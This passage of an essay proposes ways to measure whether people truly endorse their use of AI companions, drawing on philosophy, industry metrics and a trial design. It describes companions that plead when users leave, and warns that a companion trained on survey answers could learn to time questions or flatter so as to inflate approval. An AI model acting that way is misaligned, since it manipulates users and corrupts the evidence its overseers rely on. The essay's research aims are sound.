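Suppose someone had told Ben in his second month that he was starting to find his friends tiring, largely because he spent every evening with a companion that never disagreed with him and pleaded when he left. If he would have stopped this change, his present preference fails Christman's test, even though he now approves of it. The shy man would probably have let the choir change him, because he hoped to become less shy. Kirk and colleagues quote a blogger who fell in love with an AI character without meaning to and felt "emotionally hijacked". The blogger seems to be rejecting how the attachment arose, however pleasant it was.

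Slow changes are harder to judge. Each month Ben might accept the next month's small change, even though in March he would have resisted the whole development. Christman's wording doesn't settle which of these reactions counts. If Ben only has to accept each step, a companion that changes him slowly enough could lead him almost anywhere.

Mele also notices that the rationality requirement applies only to reflection on how the desire developed. A man could therefore pass even if he now refuses to consider anything that counts against his companion. Mele reports that Christman wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well.

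Hyun defines authentic values as those whose history is free of coercion and manipulation. On this definition, if the companion's pleas were manipulative and produced Ben's new values, those values aren't authentic, even if he wouldn't have minded.

But a bad history doesn't show that the result is bad for the person. A woman whose brother lied to get her to a dance class may go on to love dancing for forty years. We can use these tests to judge how much weight Ben's approval deserves, but we would still have to find out by other means whether the companion is good for him.

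### Why Ben's earlier judgement isn't safe either

Paul's work on transformative experience gives a reason to be cautious about trusting the values Ben had before he met the companion, even though it couldn't have influenced them. Like Sobel, Paul thinks that people can learn what some things are like only by experiencing them. Some of these experiences also change a person's core preferences, values or goals, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. Before Ben had talked to a companion every night for months, he may not have known what that was like, so the −2 he gave it could have been a poor guess.

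Some philosophers think people can know more in advance than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Elizabeth Harman's argument that caring for a much younger sibling gives someone evidence of what parenthood is like. Similarly, a man who has had close friends online may have some idea of what having an AI companion would be like.

People can also learn from what others report, but Sarah Moss points out that a general figure applies to you only if you know you aren't an exception. Suppose that 70% of new users are glad after six months that they started, but only 20% of those who already had trouble putting their phones down are. Until Ben knows whether he is in that smaller group, he can't treat 70% as his own chance of being glad. The companion may also have changed the people who say they are glad.

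### What evidence the tests would need

| Test | Evidence needed about the companion's influence |
| --- | --- |
| Approval at the end | None, so a companion can pass by changing its user |
| At least as good as inaction by every reachable set of values | Which values companions can produce, and how people who hold them score each option |
| Bounded influence | How users' values change over months, compared with those of similar people under the baseline |
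| Christman's test | How the desire developed, and how the user would have reacted to knowing this at the time |
| Hyun's definition | Whether the change depends on coercion or manipulation |
| Paul's account | How new users' forecasts compare with what they report later |

For the inaction test, Carroll and colleagues suggest learning the range of possible values from many different people, assuming that two people in the same cognitive state make the same judgments and change in the same ways. Researchers could ask new users, heavy users and people who have quit to score the same descriptions of an evening. That would show how the groups differ, but heavy users may have had different values from the start. To find out what the companion had changed, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use it and measure their values before, during and after several months of use.

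Christman's test needs records from the time, such as notes from Ben's first weeks, because he may now remember his friends as having always been dull. Researchers could also give new users a truthful account of how earlier users' tastes had changed and ask whether they would want to prevent the same change in themselves. These users would at least be judging the whole change before it had begun.

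To test for manipulation, a company could switch off the pleas for a random half of its new adult users and follow both groups for six months. If both groups came to value their friends less, and by the same amount, the pleas would probably not be the cause, though something else about the companion might be. If only the users who received the pleas came to value their friends less, that would be a good reason to give less weight to Ben's approval.

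## How reflective endorsement could be measured

At least one large AI company already uses reflective endorsement as a standard. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so their reliance is fine. That changes if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is against their interests. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

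This gives Claude a standard but no way to check whether a user meets it. If Ben's companion ran on Claude, the model would have his messages, but it would have no information about which friends he hadn't called or what he would say about his evenings with the companion after a month without it.

### What companies measure

Anthropic has come closest to measuring endorsement, in a survey of its own customers. *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) links wellbeing more closely to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. The Chinese outlet Huxiu gives the figures. Researchers surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026 and 624 of them again six months later. They scored each person's "intentionality", meaning whether the person used AI deliberately and could control that use. About 69% said they could easily go a day without AI, but more than a third sometimes used it out of habit when they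 didn't need it.

Intentionality was correlated with all four of the study's wellbeing measures, most strongly with people's sense of self (0.36). Hours of use, active days and number of conversations had no clear correlation with wellbeing. A correlation of 0.36 means intentionality accounts for about 13% of the variation in sense of self (0.36² ≈ 0.13), but it doesn't show which causes which. People who feel low may find it harder to act deliberately. People can also deliberately use a product they would reject if they knew more about it.

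OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, regular return visits show only that a product is no worse than nothing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To keep that commitment, the company needs a way to tell beneficial time from the rest. The figures it released about teenagers in October 2026 don't make this distinction. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% used ChatGPT for more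 than three hours at a stretch.

OpenAI measures what it calls emotional reliance, such as an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show possible signs of heightened attachment, or 1.5 million people per billion users. When clinicians judged whether replies on mental health, reliance and suicide were desirable, they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

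The company also tests its models on simulated users who try to draw out bad replies. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on models released that August, 96.1% of one model's messages in the emotional reliance test complied with company policy, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI considers the two largely comparable. These scores help show whether ChatGPT encourages dependence, but they don't include real users' opinions of their own reliance.

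### Asking people afterwards

The simplest method is to ask people about how they have spent their time. In the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues, one executive wants to interrupt users now and then and ask, on a scale from 1 to 10, how far they are doing what they most want to do. Another would show them a timeline of their past activity and ask how well it matches what their ideal self would have done. Users would answer the first question while still absorbed in the product and the second after they have stopped using it.

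Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021) used questions of this kind in *Reflect, not Regret*, which followed 29 Android users for a week. How often people regretted using an app depended on which part of it they had used. For example, they might open Instagram to search for something and regret being sidetracked by suggested posts. A companion's user could value a conversation but regret what came after the first goodbye, so researchers should ask about each part separately.

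Another executive objects that regret is an imperfect guide. People can regret whichever life they chose because the alternative looks better, and they can fail to regret a bad choice because they don't know what they missed. Ben, for example, may feel no regret over an evening with a friend that never happened.

### Limits set in advance

Researchers can also ask people what they want before the temptation starts, then compare the answers with their logs. But Ben gives up nothing by saying "twenty minutes", so he might say it because it sounds respectable.

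A commitment device lets people show that they want to use an app less by restricting their own future use. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American Android users and let some of them set daily limits on their apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people couldn't lift it on impulse. Nobody paid them to set limits, but access to the tool cut their use of apps such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The researchers fitted an economic model to the experiment and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use.

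That 31% depends on treating the plan made in advance as what the person really wants, and Bernheim and Rangel found that choices alone couldn't justify that assumption. Limits also miss people who don't realise they need one, and participants tended to underestimate how much they would use the apps. A limit can also come from shame. Farah, the paramedic who thinks it is pathetic to talk to a chatbot, might set hers to zero and sleep worse.

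### The price of giving it up

Economists often value a free product by asking how much people would have to be paid to go without it. To get honest answers, they make the offer real. Each person names the smallest sum they would accept to give up the product for a month, and a computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the sum they named, they are paid the offer and must give up the product for the month. Otherwise they keep the product and are paid nothing. Naming a higher sum can't raise the offer, so people have no reason to exaggerate.

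People might also demand a high price to give up a product that exploits them, though. Parfit's addict gets no pleasure from his injections, but he might demand a fortune to miss one. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues found that people paid to leave Facebook for four weeks valued it less afterwards. The price someone names before a break may therefore partly reflect habit or a poor forecast of life without the product, so it is worth asking again after the break.

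Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) added a second question in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They found that students would need to be paid about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks, and $47 to leave Instagram, if other students stayed. But on average, students would pay $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. People can strongly want a product because it exists and others use it, yet still prefer that it didn't exist.

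Nobody joins a companion app because their friends are on it, so this trap would have to work by making other people less available. If everyone in a student corridor spends the evening with a companion, a student who gives hers up still has nobody to talk to. She might ask for $50 to quit alone but happily quit for nothing if the whole corridor did. Researchers would need both prices to tell whether she likes the companion or uses it only because everyone else is busy with theirs. Neither price is a clean measure of benefit, because prices also reflect income, and Ben might ask for more simply because he would feel guilty about leaving.

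### Building the version people say they want

A company can build the version of a product that people say they want and see whether it serves them better, instead of asking whether they endorse the current one. In *Tailoring Recommendation Algorithms to Ideal Preferences Makes Users Better Off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues tried this with 6,488 people. One algorithm recommended content based on people's actual preferences, and another based on what they would ideally prefer. The second got somewhat fewer clicks, but its users felt better off and thought their time was better spent. They were also more willing to pay for the service and to use it again, so a company that looked only at clicks would have chosen the wrong version even for its own purposes.

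Following stated preferences can also have unwelcome effects. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based feed amplified angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and that users didn't prefer the political posts it chose for them. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, but may have shown people more posts from their own side. A companion built to follow stated preferences might agree with its user about everything because he asked it to.

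### Reflection with a guide

All these methods assume that people know what they want when someone asks. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tried to help people work it out. In their first study, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple farming game was behaving respectfully. Each person commented on a few examples. A language model then guessed which features of the behaviour mattered to them, suggested others to consider, and asked for their response. It then used the whole conversation to predict how they would judge new examples.

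Its predictions scored 68% for accuracy, compared with 59% for a similar system that skipped the reflective dialogue. In a second study, in which nine people judged dilemmas facing a self-driving car, the scores were 65% and 53%. But reflection doesn't always produce the most accurate predictions. In the second study, small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's judgements, without any dialogue, reached 79%.

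Some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from the model influencing the people whose judgements it was predicting. They judged the test examples after the dialogue, and several had changed their idea of respect in response to the model's suggestions.

In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built reflection into a feed of short videos. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts asks viewers, while they scroll, whether they want more of a certain kind of video. It then steers the feed accordingly by simulating activity on their behalf and adding and removing videos. In a ten-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a version that left them to update their preferences themselves. Compass users revised their preferences 11.5 times each on average, while the other group made one revision in total. One person in the other group forgot the system existed. Compass users spent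 59% of their viewing time on the kinds of videos they had asked for, compared with 21% in the other group.

But the two groups didn't differ clearly in how many unwanted videos they saw, and Compass users didn't rate their time as significantly better spent. With 15 people, the study could easily have missed such differences. Most preferences were about topics, such as restaurants in New York, and few were about compulsive use. If a companion asked similar questions, its user might tell it to talk less about football and never think to mention how it responds to goodbyes.

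### Little of this evidence concerns companions

Most of the evidence for these instruments comes from social media, where people choose among posts and videos. A companion's user may also feel loyalty, guilt or grief, any of which could affect the limit they set, the price they name or the verdict they give. The companion studies have used only parts of these methods. Guingrich and Graziano counted the people who kept using Replika after the payments stopped, and Kirk and colleagues recorded who stayed to say goodbye. Neither trial asked people to set a limit in advance or to give a considered verdict during a break. Zhao and colleagues paid people to stop using AI assistants, but those people had used them mainly for practical tasks.

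### People who misjudge their own reasons

Even a sincere and careful answer can be wrong about what drives a person's choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help to draft. The emails differed in urgency, the effort needed to write a reply, the importance of the sender, and whether they were routine. Afterwards, people ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had almost no effect on their 750 choices, in which effort mattered most.

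A system that weighted the four factors the way people said they weighted them predicted 57.7% of the choices. Equal weights predicted 58.9%, and weights drawn from people's behaviour predicted 61.3%. Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from behaviour, not surveys.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to companions. The "behaviour" in this study meant calm choices between written scenarios, with no pressure towards either option, whereas Ben's behaviour at half past ten includes his response to a plea. The gap between the systems was also under four percentage points, and people ranked effort almost as highly as urgency (2.18 on average against 2.06, where 1 is the most important). The study does show that people are unreliable about *why* they want something, but they may still be right about whether they want it. Researchers should therefore use a survey to ask Ben whether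 he would choose last night's conversation again, and an experiment to find out what kept him there.

People can also endorse choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they hadn't chosen. Similarly, if an interviewer tells Ben that he *chose* to spend twenty hours a month past his limit, he may come up with reasons why he wanted to. It would be better to show him the log without comment.

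### When the companion asks the questions

A company could have the companion itself ask Ben whether he is happy with how much they talk. This would be cheap, and he might be franker with the companion than with a stranger. But he may not want to hurt its feelings. In the goodbye experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, many people were polite to a chatbot they had used for fifteen minutes. If half of all users endorse their companion, and four in ten of the others say they do to spare its feelings, the company would record 70% approval.

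The choice of answers matters too. OpenAI's break reminder, as the company presented it in August 2025, asks people who have been chatting for a while whether this is a good time for a break, and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither fits someone who wants to stop because the conversation didn't help. The wording is harmless enough in a nudge, but if the responses were used as a measurement, every departure would count as a success.

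Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations to find out how often AI undermines people's own judgement. In July the company introduced a way for people to reflect on how they use Claude. Huxiu reports that in Anthropic's wellbeing study, Claude scored the attitudes to AI that people expressed in interviews and rated 80% of them as positive. Those scores may well be accurate, but someone should check a sample of them because Claude is the product under discussion.

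The problem gets worse if a company trains the companion on the answers, because the companion could learn to ask just after a comforting conversation, or to describe the past month in a flattering way. The people who ask the questions should therefore earn nothing from the app, contact users outside it, and keep individual answers from the company.

### A trial for a companion app

A trial could combine these instruments so that each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. University researchers would run it with the company's cooperation and recruit adults who already talk to a companion most evenings.

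| When | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Before week 1 | Users write down what they want from the companion and how long they want to talk each night |
| Weeks 1–4 | They use the app freely, and on a random half of nights the companion accepts the first goodbye |
| Weeks 5–8 | A random half of users take a break, while the comparison group carries on as in weeks 1–4 |
| Weeks 4 and 8 | Researchers show all users their own records and ask for a verdict |
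| Weeks 9–16 | Everyone chooses whether to use the app, in which version, and with or without a binding limit |

Nobody enforces the limits in the first four weeks, because the researchers need to see whether people keep to them. On two random evenings a week, the researchers text users to ask how much they are enjoying the conversation. The next morning, they text users to ask which parts of it they would choose again.

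On the other half of nights, the companion responds to goodbyes as it normally does. The trial therefore exposes nobody to more pleading than they already get. It also gives evidence about each person separately. Suppose Ben stays for 60 minutes on ordinary nights and 25 on nights when the companion lets him go, and that his sessions vary from night to night with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. With 14 nights of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

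20 × √(1/14 + 1/14) ≈ 7.6 minutes

His 35-minute difference is more than four times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance. One night's plea could affect the next night's session, which would make the comparison less clear.

The researchers ask for users' verdict in week 8, late in the break, when the first sadness has had time to fade. They ask whether users would choose the companion again, for how long each night and in which version, and how much they would need to be paid to stay away for another month. They also ask how well users have lately been getting what they wrote down at the start. Half of the users first see their hours, and the other half first see the good moments they reported. A week later, the researchers repeat the main questions with that order reversed to see whether the presentation changes anyone's answers.

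The comparison group answers the same questions at the same time. Without it, the researchers couldn't tell whether a change in people's verdicts came from the break or from two months of thinking about their habits. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% endorsement in one group and 60% in the other, the trial needs about 360 people in each group at the end. If a quarter drop out, it has to start with 960 in total.

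Anyone who says the companion is keeping them alive should not take the break, so the results would not apply to them.

### Which answers would count as what

The researchers should publish their criteria before the trial starts, including how far over a limit counts as "well over". These would be reasonable:

| | Satisfied | Exploited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Close to the limit, or over it without regret | Well over the limit, with regret the next morning |
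| Verdict | Would choose it again for about as long, before and during the break | Would reject the extra time, before and during the break |
| Purpose | The companion serves what the user wrote down | The extra time adds little or nothing to it |
| Goodbyes | Sessions are about as long when the companion lets the user go | Sessions are much shorter when the companion lets the user go |

Any other combination is undecided. The criteria can apply to only part of someone's use. If Ben says during his break that he would gladly go back for twenty minutes a night but regrets the rest, his first twenty minutes satisfy a preference and the next forty exploit one. Ana runs over her limit when a rehearsal is going well, but her preference is satisfied because she is glad of it the next morning and finds during the break that she puts off the conversations she most needs to have.

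If someone runs well over his limit on both kinds of night and regrets it, his case is undecided. The cause might be his own habits, or a tactic that the trial didn't switch off, such as notifications or flattery. The researchers could randomise those tactics next.

Users who approve of the companion in week 4 but reject it during the break in week 8 are also undecided. The break may have shown them what they had been missing while using it, or they may have forgotten how much the conversations helped. Their behavior in weeks 9–16 gives a clue. A user who goes back, sets a binding limit and is content with it two months later has probably found the amount she wants.

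Farah's case would be undecided because she condemns the companion but sleeps worse without it. Elias can't leave his mother in the evenings, so a break would only leave him with nobody to talk to, and the trial would also have to pay for a carer.
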